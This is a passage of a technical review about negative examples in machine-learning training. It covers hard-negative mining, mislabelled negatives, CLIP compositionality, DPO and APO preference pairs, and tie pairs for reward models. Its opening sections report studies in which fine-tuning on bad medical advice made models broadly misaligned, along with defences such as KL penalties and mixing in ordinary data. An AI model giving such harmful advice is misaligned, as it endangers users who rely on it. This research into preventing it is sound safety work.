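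In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions, to find out why models learn the broad rule instead. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They then mixed in good advice from other domains, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The broad misalignment disappeared only when they cut the bad advice to one part in twelve, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They found no mixture that trained the model to give bad medical advice reliably without also making it broadly misaligned.

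Penalizing changes outside medicine worked. For each medical example, Turner and colleagues had GPT-4o write a parallel one in another domain, such as finance, with as similar a structure as possible. During training, they penalized the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original and fine-tuned models on these parallel examples. This kept the model's predictions outside medicine close to what they had been. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The parallel examples resemble near misses, but Turner and colleagues used them to show where the model should stay unchanged, not as further answers to imitate.

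When Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and continued training on bad medical advice, the model lost its narrow behaviour and became broadly misaligned again. The broad solution fitted even the medical training data better than the narrow one, required smaller changes to the model and was more robust to random disturbance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a similar result. None of the 29 learning schedules it tested improved broad alignment while keeping the training loss as low.

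A rule of always giving bad advice could fit medical training data better than a rule of giving bad advice only on medical questions. One hypothesis, from the discussion of Turner and colleagues' post, is that a model with the narrow rule has to decide whether each question is medical. If someone asks about a pain in the jaw, the model may be only 95% sure, so it gives the bad answer a lower probability and incurs a higher loss. A model with the broad rule doesn't need to make that distinction. If this is right, the broad rule is both easier to learn and slightly more accurate on the training data, unlike the shortcuts in the grammar tasks.

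### Did 5% of ordinary data solve the problem?

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) got a much more hopeful result by adding a small amount of ordinary, harmless instruction data to the harmful examples. The table shows their results for bad medical advice with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. An ideal method would lower the middle column and leave the last one unchanged.

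| Training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With 5% ordinary data, chosen at random | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% ordinary data, chosen by the gap between models | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| With a KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |

Across medical, legal, security and coding data, random additions reduced broad misalignment by 78% to 95%. Selected additions reduced it more in all four domains. The researchers selected answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, then removed refusals. These were, in effect, the examples that best distinguished good behaviour from broad misbehaviour. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be chance.

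The KL penalty weakened the medical behaviour here, probably because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the medical training data, whereas Turner and colleagues applied it only outside medicine. It also stopped the model from learning an unfamiliar task, arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings. On the first level of difficulty, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%, while training with the penalty stayed at zero.

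The two studies reached different conclusions about whether added data can keep bad behaviour narrow. Turner and colleagues added good advice from other domains, which resembles the bad medical advice in form, while Kaczér and colleagues added general instructions, which are mostly easy negatives. The easy negatives appeared to work better, but *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) investigated the disagreement on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that no single property of the added data explained it. Much of the difference came from the evaluation. Making the test prompts longer substantially changed the measured misalignment, so whether 5% appears to be enough depends partly on prompt length.

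## How hard should a negative example be?

In Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, easy negatives were enough to stop most of the bad medical advice from spreading to other topics. They also take little effort to collect, because almost any unrelated text will do. Near misses are harder to find, write and label, so they are worth using only if a model learns noticeably more from them.

### Near misses against easier wrong answers

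Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared the two directly using ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the correct answer is "table salt" and one wrong option is "salt water".

They fine-tuned two versions of the same language model, which they call heads. The positive head learned to give correct answers, and the negative head learned to give wrong answers to the same questions. To choose among the options for a new question, they scored each option by how much likelier it was under the positive head than under the negative one:

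**score = ln P₊(answer | question) − ln P₋(answer | question)**

Suppose the positive head gives the wrong answer, "salt water", a slightly higher log-probability per character than the right one, "table salt" (−1.0 against −1.1). The negative head gives a much larger gap in the same direction (−0.6 against −1.4). Subtracting the negative head's values from the positive head's gives scores of −0.4 for "salt water" and +0.3 for "table salt", which corrects the positive head's mistake.

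The table shows the accuracy of two small open models on ARC and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the right ending for a short description.

| Training | Mistral-7B, ARC | Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | Llama 3.2 3B, ARC | Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 83.2 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| Correct answers only | 66.3 | 84.7 | 54.9 | 72.5 |
| Correct and wrong answers | 81.2 | 96.3 | 73.2 | 90.7 |

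Most of the gain on ARC came suddenly, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points in only eight more training steps. By contrast, doubling the correct answers added less than one point on average. The extra data alone does not explain the jump. When Hamdan and Yuret used the untrained model as the positive head, so that all the fine-tuning data were wrong answers, the results were fairly similar. They conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, since a few hundred wrong answers cannot supply the facts for 1,172 new questions.

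They then varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question about compounds, the negative head could learn from "salt water", from "reduce the energy requirements" (a wrong answer to a different ARC question) or from "is playing the piano" (a wrong ending from HellaSwag). More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even the HellaSwag endings brought accuracy to about 70%. Near misses added 15 points to training on correct answers, so roughly four of those points did not depend on the wrong answers resembling a correct one.

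The method can only compare options it is given. Two separate heads cannot easily generate text, so Hamdan and Yuret suggest using them to check answers. Preference training with rejected responses aims to improve what an assistant writes, and their results do not show that near misses would do this.

### Did the negative head learn what wrong answers look like?

The wrong options in ARC's training and test questions come from the same benchmark, so they may be worded in similar ways. If so, the negative head could identify a wrong option from its wording, without any knowledge of science.

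Style is probably not the whole explanation, because wrong answers borrowed from other ARC questions helped less than the near misses despite having the same general style. But some stylistic clues could depend on the question. "Salt water" might look like a wrong option because it sounds close to the right one, and that clue would be lost if it were moved to another question.

The benefit from HellaSwag endings can't come from ARC's style either. It may arise because a head trained on unrelated endings learns to ignore the question. Subtracting that head's score would then remove the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere and favour answers that the question makes more likely.

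Hamdan and Yuret also tracked the probabilities of different answers to test questions. As training continued, the negative head made wrong answers more probable and correct ones less probable, although its fine-tuning data contained no correct answers. It also raised the probability of wrong answers to other ARC questions, but by less. Some general familiarity with ARC's wrong answers would produce that smaller rise.

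The HellaSwag results are more doubtful. In that benchmark, people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the jump from 85% to 96% could partly reflect the model detecting machine-written text. One test would be to score the endings with the question removed. If the negative head could still pick out the wrong ones, it would be relying on style. Hamdan and Yuret do not report this test.

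### Why easy negatives teach an embedding model little

Much of the other evidence about difficulty comes from embedding models, which turn a text or image into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two items are. A search engine can embed millions of passages in advance, then embed each new question and return the passages closest to it.

Developers usually train these models by *contrastive learning*. For each question, the model has to give a positive passage a higher similarity score than a set of negatives. If the positive scores s₊ and the negatives score s₁ to sₘ, the usual loss is

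**loss = −ln [ e^s₊ / (e^s₊ + e^s₁ + … + e^sₘ) ]**

The gradient determines how strongly training pushes each score up or down. For a negative example, the size of the gradient is that example's share of the total in the denominator. The table shows this calculation for the question "How many kilohertz are in a megahertz?", using invented scores.

| Passage | Score | e^score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
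| Positive: a megahertz is 1,000 kilohertz | 8 | 2,981 | 73.1% |
| Hard negative: megahertz as a measure of processor speed | 7 | 1,097 | 26.9% |
| Easy negative: repairing an Achilles tendon | 1 | 2.7 | 0.07% |

Training lowers the hard negative's score about 400 times as strongly as the easy one's. With both negatives the loss is 0.31, but with only the easy one it would be 0.0009, which leaves almost no error to correct. An easy negative is useful early in training, when the model may still give it a high score, but loses its value as the model improves.

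### Hard, but not the hardest

An older loss makes the point even more sharply. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition system on triplets: an anchor photograph, a positive of the same person and a negative of somebody else. With d as the squared distance between two embeddings, their loss was

**loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 0.2)**

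If the positive is at a distance of 0.5 and the negative at 1.5, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from the triplet. A negative at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, and one at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4.

Schroff and colleagues warned that if the closest negative were chosen every time, wrongly labelled and badly photographed faces would dominate training. They also found that the hardest negatives could make the model collapse early on, so that it gave every face the same embedding. Collapsing reduces the loss on these negatives, because the loss is above 0.2 when a negative is closer than the positive and exactly 0.2 when all the embeddings are the same.

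They avoided this by using *semi-hard* negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin of 0.2. In the example, their distances are between 0.5 and 0.7. Their loss is below 0.2, so collapsing would raise it to 0.2.

In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) replaced the cut-off with an adjustable weighting. They weighted each negative in proportion to e^(βs), where s is its similarity to the anchor. When β is zero, all negatives get the same weight. In the kilohertz example, the hard passage would get about 1.8 times the weight of the easy one with a β of 0.1, and about 400 times with a β of 1. This is in addition to the larger gradient the hard passage already receives.

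Robinson and colleagues designed their method for unlabeled data, where a randomly chosen "negative" may belong to the same class as the anchor. They estimated how much such examples contribute to the loss and subtracted that amount. The correction is approximate, and its errors do more harm as β rises, because the items most similar to the anchor are also the most likely to share its class. The researchers therefore left β for the developer to tune.

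### The hardest negatives are often mislabelled

A *mislabelled negative* is an example that a developer uses as a negative although it belongs to the concept. Search researchers usually call it a false negative. Search datasets contain many of them because nobody can check every passage against every question. MS MARCO, a widely used dataset of questions from Microsoft's Bing, has 8.8 million passages but on average only 1.1 labelled positives per question. Developers treat all the other passages as negatives by default.

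Treating unlabelled passages as negatives does little harm when researchers pick them at random, since very few passages answer any given question. Hard-negative mining instead picks the passages that a model ranks highest, which is where the unlabelled positives are. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) inspected the top unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were positives or highly relevant. The contrastive loss makes this worse because it pushes hardest against the highest-scoring negatives.

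They measured the effect with mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. The table shows the averages, multiplied by 100.

| Negatives used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| 511 random negatives per question | 32.4 |
| 4,095 random negatives per question | 33.3 |
| Random negatives plus unchecked hard negatives | 26.0 |
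| Random negatives plus checked hard negatives | 36.4 |

Using eight times as many random negatives raised the score by about one point. Adding hard negatives lowered it by seven points when they were unchecked and raised it by three when they had been checked. Qu and colleagues checked them with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and the passage together. This is more accurate than comparing two embeddings but too slow for searching millions of passages. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder gave it a relevance score below 0.1. For the kilohertz question, the check removed the second-ranked passage, which gave 0.005 megahertz as 5 kilohertz, and kept the fourteenth-ranked passage, which was about processor speeds.

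An easier safeguard is to leave out negatives that score too close to the positive. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes models that search images of document pages. Their developers kept only negatives whose similarity score was below 95% of the positive's. The idea is similar to FaceNet's semi-hard rule. But the cutoff also discards any genuine near miss above it and keeps any mislabelled negative below it.

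### Remove them or relabel them?

Language models can now check for mislabelled negatives. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for them in seven search datasets and GPT-4o to confirm them. By the paper's counts, 67% of MS MARCO's training questions had at least one mislabelled negative among roughly 25 hard negatives per question, although its text gives the figure as 56%.

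They then tried three remedies: dropping every affected question, removing only the mislabelled negatives, and relabelling those negatives as positives. The table shows search quality on BEIR, a collection of search tests, as nDCG@10 multiplied by 100. The score is higher when relevant results appear nearer the top. "New" refers to the seven of the 16 tests whose datasets were not in the training data.

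| Treatment | E5, all 16 | E5, 7 new | Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | Qwen2.5-7B, 7 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 44.1 |
| Drop affected questions | 50.6 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Remove mislabelled negatives | 51.1 | 43.1 | 50.2 | 43.3 |
| Relabel them as positives | 51.5 | 44.5 | 51.8 | 45.4 |

Removing the bad negatives made little difference, and for Qwen it slightly lowered the scores. The effect was large in RocketQA, probably because far more of its negatives were mislabelled. Most of the affected questions in Thakur and colleagues' data had only one mislabelled negative, so most of their hard negatives were already correctly labelled. Relabelling helped more, probably because it also gave the model new positives, which looked different enough from the original ones that the annotators had missed them.

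Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, relabelled some mined negatives and removed others. A language model, Qwen3-32B, copied out the part of each passage that best answered the question, if there was one, and then ranked these extracts. Passages that ranked above the labelled positive became positives. The procedure dropped as ambiguous those that ranked below it but still contained some kind of answer. On average, it relabelled 1.6 of every ten mined negatives and dropped 2.2.

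For an embedding model based on Mistral-7B, the BEIR score was 54.6 without treatment, 54.7 with removal alone, 55.1 with relabelling alone and 55.4 with both. For E5, Choi and colleagues report corresponding scores of 50.8, 51.0, 51.1 and 52.1, which show a larger gain from combining the two steps. However, their E5 scores for relabelling alone match, on all 16 tests, the scores that Thakur and colleagues published for a different treatment, removal based on GPT-4o-mini's judgements. This looks like a copying error, so the evidence that the two steps work much better together is weak.

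The quality of the judge matters too. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as judge, the procedure changed seven in ten negatives, and E5's score fell to 50.1, lower than with no treatment. Even the larger judge agreed only modestly with people about which negatives were mislabelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### When every edit changes the label

Mislabelled negatives teach a model to reject examples it should accept. Correctly labelled near misses can do the same if the training data includes no small changes that leave the label unchanged.

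The clearest evidence concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP often fails to distinguish a correct caption from one that attaches the right words to the wrong things, such as "the open cat and the crouched door" for a picture of a crouched cat and an open door. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced NegCLIP, a version trained with such false captions as hard negatives, which a program generated by swapping two words or phrases in a true caption. NegCLIP and similar models scored much better than CLIP on tests with the same kind of false caption.

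*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that models could do well on these tests without seeing the image. Programs had written the false captions by rule, and many were absurd or ungrammatical, such as "The grass is eating the horse." Models that judged only whether a caption was plausible or grammatical beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tests. A model trained on such captions could have learned to spot odd sentences, much as Hamdan and Yuret's negative head could have learned a style of wrong answer. Hsieh and colleagues built a new test in which ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, people checked them, and a final selection removed the remaining text-only clues. Training with hard negatives brought only limited improvements on this test.

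*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added hard positives to the tests. If the original caption is "cutting board next to pan", "cutting board far from pan" is a hard negative and "cutting board near pan" is a hard positive. A model should rank the false caption below both true ones.

The table shows results for captions with one word or phrase replaced. The usual test compares only the original and the false caption. The last three columns show where the false caption ranked among all three captions. DAC-LLM is an earlier model trained with hard negatives and extra captions written by a language model. Kamath and colleagues trained the three models below it.

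| Model | Usual test | Below both true captions | Between them | Above both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 11.0% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Hard positives only | 58.5% | 49.8% | 15.8% | 34.4% |
| Both | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 25.1% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On the usual test, DAC-LLM is 26 points better than CLIP. On the stricter test, which requires the false caption to rank below both the original and a harmless rewording, it is only two points better. When DAC-LLM ranked the false caption in the middle, it almost always ranked the original first and the rewording last. On average, it scored the rewordings slightly lower than the false captions.

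Kamath and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Every edited caption in the training data was false, so a model could succeed by detecting edits without learning which ones change the meaning. Training on hard positives alone taught the opposite shortcut, that edits never change the meaning.

Hard negatives still helped somewhat. The seven earlier models were each compared with CLIP on two types of edit, and accuracy on the stricter test rose in 11 of the 14 comparisons, although the false caption also ended up in the middle more often in ten of them. The gains looked larger on the usual test than they were, but in most cases there was a real improvement.

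Training on both kinds of edit gave the best result on the stricter test, 58.0%. That model was also trained on 50% more captions than the one trained only on hard negatives, so some of its advantage could come from the extra data. The exact balance mattered little, since accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when the researchers reduced the weight of the hard negatives to a quarter.

Ordinary paraphrases did not reliably substitute for hard positives. Adding paraphrases to SVLC, an earlier method, barely changed strict accuracy on replaced words but cut it from 61.6% to 45.4% on swapped phrases. The type of hard positive also mattered. A model trained only on replaced words ranked the false caption between the two true ones for 26.5% of the swapped phrases, compared with 22.9% for the model trained on both types.

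Hard-negative training can also weaken a model's other abilities. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) reports that it often reduces CLIP's general performance, though Kamath and colleagues found no overall loss on standard tests. Some later methods include varied positives from the start. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, combines hard negatives with several differently worded true captions for each image.

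### Making both sides hard

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) separately measured how much each side contributes, using political opinions. They wanted an embedding model to place two statements close together if the same person would endorse both, even if the wording differed. Standard models tend to group statements by wording. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard model placed this closer to a near-copy that said "illegal" and gave religion "a place" than to a differently worded statement of the same view.

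For each of 2,000 opinions, GPT-4o wrote four versions. The hard positive expressed the same view in different words, and the hard negative reversed the view but kept most of the words. The easy positive kept both the view and the words, and the easy negative changed both. Blair and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 750 triplets that differed only in which versions they contained. They tested it on hard cases, built like the first row of the table, and on natural data, where people had voted on or rated statements across 11 topics and surveys.

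| Positive | Negative | Hard cases | Natural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | hard | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| easy | hard | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| hard | easy | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| easy | easy | 71.1% | 64.3% |
| no training | no training | 48.3% | 65.2% |

Hard negatives made most of the difference on the hard cases, and adding hard positives gained only one more point. But GPT-4o wrote those test cases from the same instructions as the hard training examples, so the natural data are a fairer test. On the natural data, a hard negative added 2.5 points compared with easy triplets, a hard positive added 1.7, and the two together added 4.2, the sum of the separate gains. Training on easy triplets left the model slightly worse than no training.

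Blair and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the method by swapping the positive and negative in some of the triplets. With 10% swapped, accuracy barely changed on natural data and fell by three points on hard cases. With 30% swapped, accuracy on hard cases fell by 16 points. Mined negatives are a harsher test than these random swaps because their errors cluster among the examples that most influence training.

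Making both sides hard creates its own shortcut. In these triplets, the right choice is nearly always the statement that shares fewer words with the original, so a model could learn to prefer different wording regardless of meaning. Blair and colleagues stopped training after 46 steps to avoid this. Similarly, if all the CSV assistant's positives were like "Which region is slipping? I've attached the export" and all its negatives were like "Convert sales.csv to JSON", it could learn to turn down any request that names a CSV file.

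## Do preference pairs that differ in one respect train models better?

Chat assistants learn from comparisons as well as labels, because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. In *preference training*, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, each made up of a better response (the *chosen response*) and a worse one (the *rejected response*). A near miss is a rejected response that closely resembles the chosen one but fails in a single respect.

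### How preference training works

The older method begins with a *reward model*, which gives each response a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, under which people choose response A over response B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

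Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, using this loss:

**loss = −ln σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where r(y) = β ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]**

Here π(y) is the probability the assistant assigns to response y after the prompt, and π_ref(y) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training. The implicit reward r(y) measures how much more likely training has made the response. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how close the assistant stays to the frozen copy.

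Before training, both rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it is also 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 15, which is a case of *likelihood displacement*.

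DPO makes the largest updates on pairs that the assistant ranks wrongly. Pairs that the assistant already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect, much like easy negatives in training an embedding model.

### Why mixed differences are ambiguous

Suppose a user asks the CSV assistant for the average of a sales column. The chosen response gives the right figure, explains that two rows were blank and offers to draw a chart. The rejected response gives only a wrong number. The chosen response is more accurate, longer and friendlier, so nobody could tell from this pair which difference mattered. Winston's program had the same problem with a scene that had both touching uprights and a wedge on top.

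Length and tone often vary with people's choices. If they didn't, collecting more pairs would help. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed DPO for a simple model that adds up weighted features. They found that an irrelevant feature generally gets some weight if chosen responses have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a feature that matters. Both conditions are properties of the data source, so collecting more pairs from that source does not remove the weight.

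An invented example shows what different kinds of pairs can correct. In each original pair, one answer is right and the other wrong, and one is long and the other short. Annotators choose the right answer in 90% of pairs and, independently, the long answer in 80%. The table shows how many points the best-fitting reward model gives an answer for being right and for being long.

| Training pairs | Points for being right | Points for being long |
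|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Original pairs, plus as many that differ only in correctness | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Original pairs, plus as many that differ only in length, with the winner picked at random | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Only pairs that differ in correctness | 2.2 | 0 |

If every training pair differs only in correctness, a reward model doesn't learn to value length. Adding such pairs to ordinary ones doesn't stop the model from favoring longer answers, because both answers in each added pair are equally long. To remove that preference, developers have to add *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length. Ties serve the same purpose as the hard positives in the CLIP experiments, from which the model learned that some edits leave the label unchanged.

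### Revising the model's own answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether more controlled pairs train a better assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs based on the same 32,000 prompts. After filtering, each set had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs.

- **Revised answers.** Llama wrote an answer, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo improved it while copying everything that needed no correction. The revision was the chosen response and the original was the rejected one.
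- **Llama's own answers, judged.** Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.
- **Other models' answers, judged.** The pairs came from an existing dataset, in which models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses.
- **Unrevised stronger answers.** GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which was always the chosen response, and Llama's answer was always the rejected one.

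They trained Llama on each set with five objectives: DPO, a paired version of KTO, plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and two new objectives, APO-zero and APO-down. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, on which Llama scored 41.45% before this training. The table shows the change in points on the June 2024 version, with the best result for each set in bold.

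| Pairs | DPO | KTO | Plain fine-tuning | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answers | +0.55 | +2.15 | +0.65 | **+7.65** | −1.05 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | +4.00 | +2.45 | +0.65 | **+4.65** | +3.65 |
| Other models' answers, judged | +1.10 | −1.00 | −1.95 | +0.80 | **+2.70** |
| Unrevised stronger answers | −5.00 | −1.20 | **+2.45** | −1.70 | −6.50 |

Revised pairs gave the largest gain, closing 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. The most useful comparison is with the unrevised answers, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both sets. With APO-zero, revised answers raised the score by 7.65 points and unrevised ones lowered it by 1.70, so access to a stronger model's writing does not explain the gain. An unrevised answer differs from Llama's in style, structure and content as well as quality, and training can reduce the loss by exploiting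 any of these differences.

The advantage over judged pairs is less secure. For each figure in the table, the researchers scored 18 training checkpoints on the test itself and reported the best. The June version has 988 questions, so the three-point lead is about 30 questions. On the August version, revised pairs led by only 0.6 points (5.95 against 5.35). On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, training on Llama's own judged answers raised the score by 7.6 points, against 5.1 for revised pairs.

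The gain was also uneven. Just over half of it came from one source of trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34% to 49%. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 44% to 39%.

### What the anchored objective adds

With DPO, the revised pairs improved the June score by only 0.55 points, compared with 4 points for the judged pairs. On the August version, the two sets performed almost equally well under DPO. The clear advantage of revised pairs therefore depended on the training objective.

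DPO controls only the gap between the two rewards. APO-zero also anchors each reward to zero, its value before training:

**APO-zero loss = −σ( r(chosen) ) + σ( r(rejected) )**

The APO-zero loss falls when the chosen response becomes more likely than before training, and when the rejected one becomes less likely. In the earlier example, the DPO loss was 0.31 whether the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses were +0.5 and −0.5 or −0.5 and −1.5. The APO-zero loss is −0.24 in the first case and −0.20 in the second, so it is lower in the case where the chosen response gains probability.

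Making the chosen response more likely makes sense only if it is better than what the model being trained already writes. Revised answers usually are better, but in the judged pairs from other models, most chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama, so making them more likely could make Llama worse. APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one more, worked best on those pairs.

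D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the rewards during training and found that DPO behaved like APO-zero at first and like APO-down later. This may explain DPO's poor result on revised pairs, since APO-down also did badly on them. On the unrevised stronger answers, every objective that used the rejected responses, including the anchored ones, lowered the June score, and only plain fine-tuning raised it.

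Plain fine-tuning on revised answers is an important comparison because it uses the improved text without any contrast. The June results for this comparison are doubtful because the figures for revised and judged answers are identical, including their averages and standard deviations. On the August version, plain fine-tuning on the revised answers raised the score by 2.7 points and APO-zero raised it by 5.95, so the contrast seems to have helped.

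### Fewer differences, or more relevant ones?

The "minimal" revisions were not very small. Turning the rejected response into the revised one took an average of 1,108 single-character edits, and the average for Llama's own judged answers was only about 14% higher, at 1,258. These pairs differ much more than two scenes in which one block has moved, so the experiment can't show what a truly minimal difference would do. The revised pairs were distinctive because most of GPT-4-turbo's changes served a purpose, whereas two independent samples from the same model also differ by chance.

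Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measured both properties, using DPO throughout. Their score for a pair rises with the quality gap between the responses, as a reward model judges it, and falls with the total difference between them:

**DCRM = ( σ(quality gap) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + difference in log-probability + 1 )**

Across the training sets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for the quality gap alone. Pairs that were closer or differed more in quality therefore tended to train models better, but the ratio of the two measures was the best predictor. Selecting new pairs by this score from existing responses improved Llama-3.2-1B in all three settings tested. The selected pairs were again only moderately closer, with the average distance for Llama's own responses falling from 434 tokens (words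 or parts of words) to 356.

In one of their comparisons, they kept the same responses and changed only how they chose the winner. Each pair had one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. When a reward model picked the winner, which was Gemma about 70% of the time, training raised Llama-3.2-1B's AlpacaEval score from 14% to 20%. When Gemma's response always won, training lowered it to 10%. The fixed labels let the model identify every winner by Gemma's style alone, without learning what made a response better. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and so did the trained model. Judged by the reward model, the fixed labels were also wrong more often, so style may not explain the whole drop.

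The two responses can probably also be too close in quality. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs by the difference between the scores that a language model gave the two responses. Pairs that differed by two or three points trained models better than pairs that differed by one point or by four or more. A one-point difference may reflect noise in the scoring, and a very large one may make the comparison too easy. This finding is about quality, though, and two responses with very similar wording can differ greatly in quality.

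### Reward models trained on controlled pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, built pairs for reward models that come closer to differing in only one respect. Their method, Crome, first prompts a language model to list the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an existing answer to make one attribute better or worse, with as few other changes as possible. For instance, it might introduce a factual error into an accurate answer. The original then becomes the chosen response and the altered copy the rejected one.

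Crome also adds ties. Changing only the irrelevant features of an answer is hard, because a paraphrase may alter its quality by accident and because nobody has a full list of irrelevant features. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by changing the question instead. They take two answers to one question and attach both to an unrelated question. Neither is now of any use, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length or style. For a tie with a score gap of Δ, the loss is

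**tie loss = −½ [ ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ) ]**

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2 in either direction.

Before training, they discarded the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranked confidently and correctly, a form of hard-negative mining. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. All three models are Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other questions.

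| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety. On hard chat questions, Crome did better than ordinary training but worse than RRM. Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome had the best average in all six comparisons with RRM, but it did worse than RRM on easy chat in five and on hard chat in three.

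Better ranking also led to better answers. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses to a prompt, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick higher in 45% of cases, RRM's higher in 22%, and the two as tied in the rest.

Crome trained on more pairs than the ordinary model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new ones, so part of its gain could come from extra data or from Gemini's knowledge. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on the type of reward model that compares two responses directly. But the ties also contributed, because every version of Crome that included some kind of tie did better than the version with only one-attribute pairs. This fits the invented example about length.

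### Which ties to add

In 2026, Moya and colleagues tested ties on their own in a task where they knew which features were irrelevant. A language model learned to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the right choice, while features such as lobby size and the age of the building only correlated with it in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, but only 64% of the time when the irrelevant features favored the wrong hotel. Adding ties between equally good hotels with very different irrelevant features raised the 64% to 87% and left the 92% unchanged.

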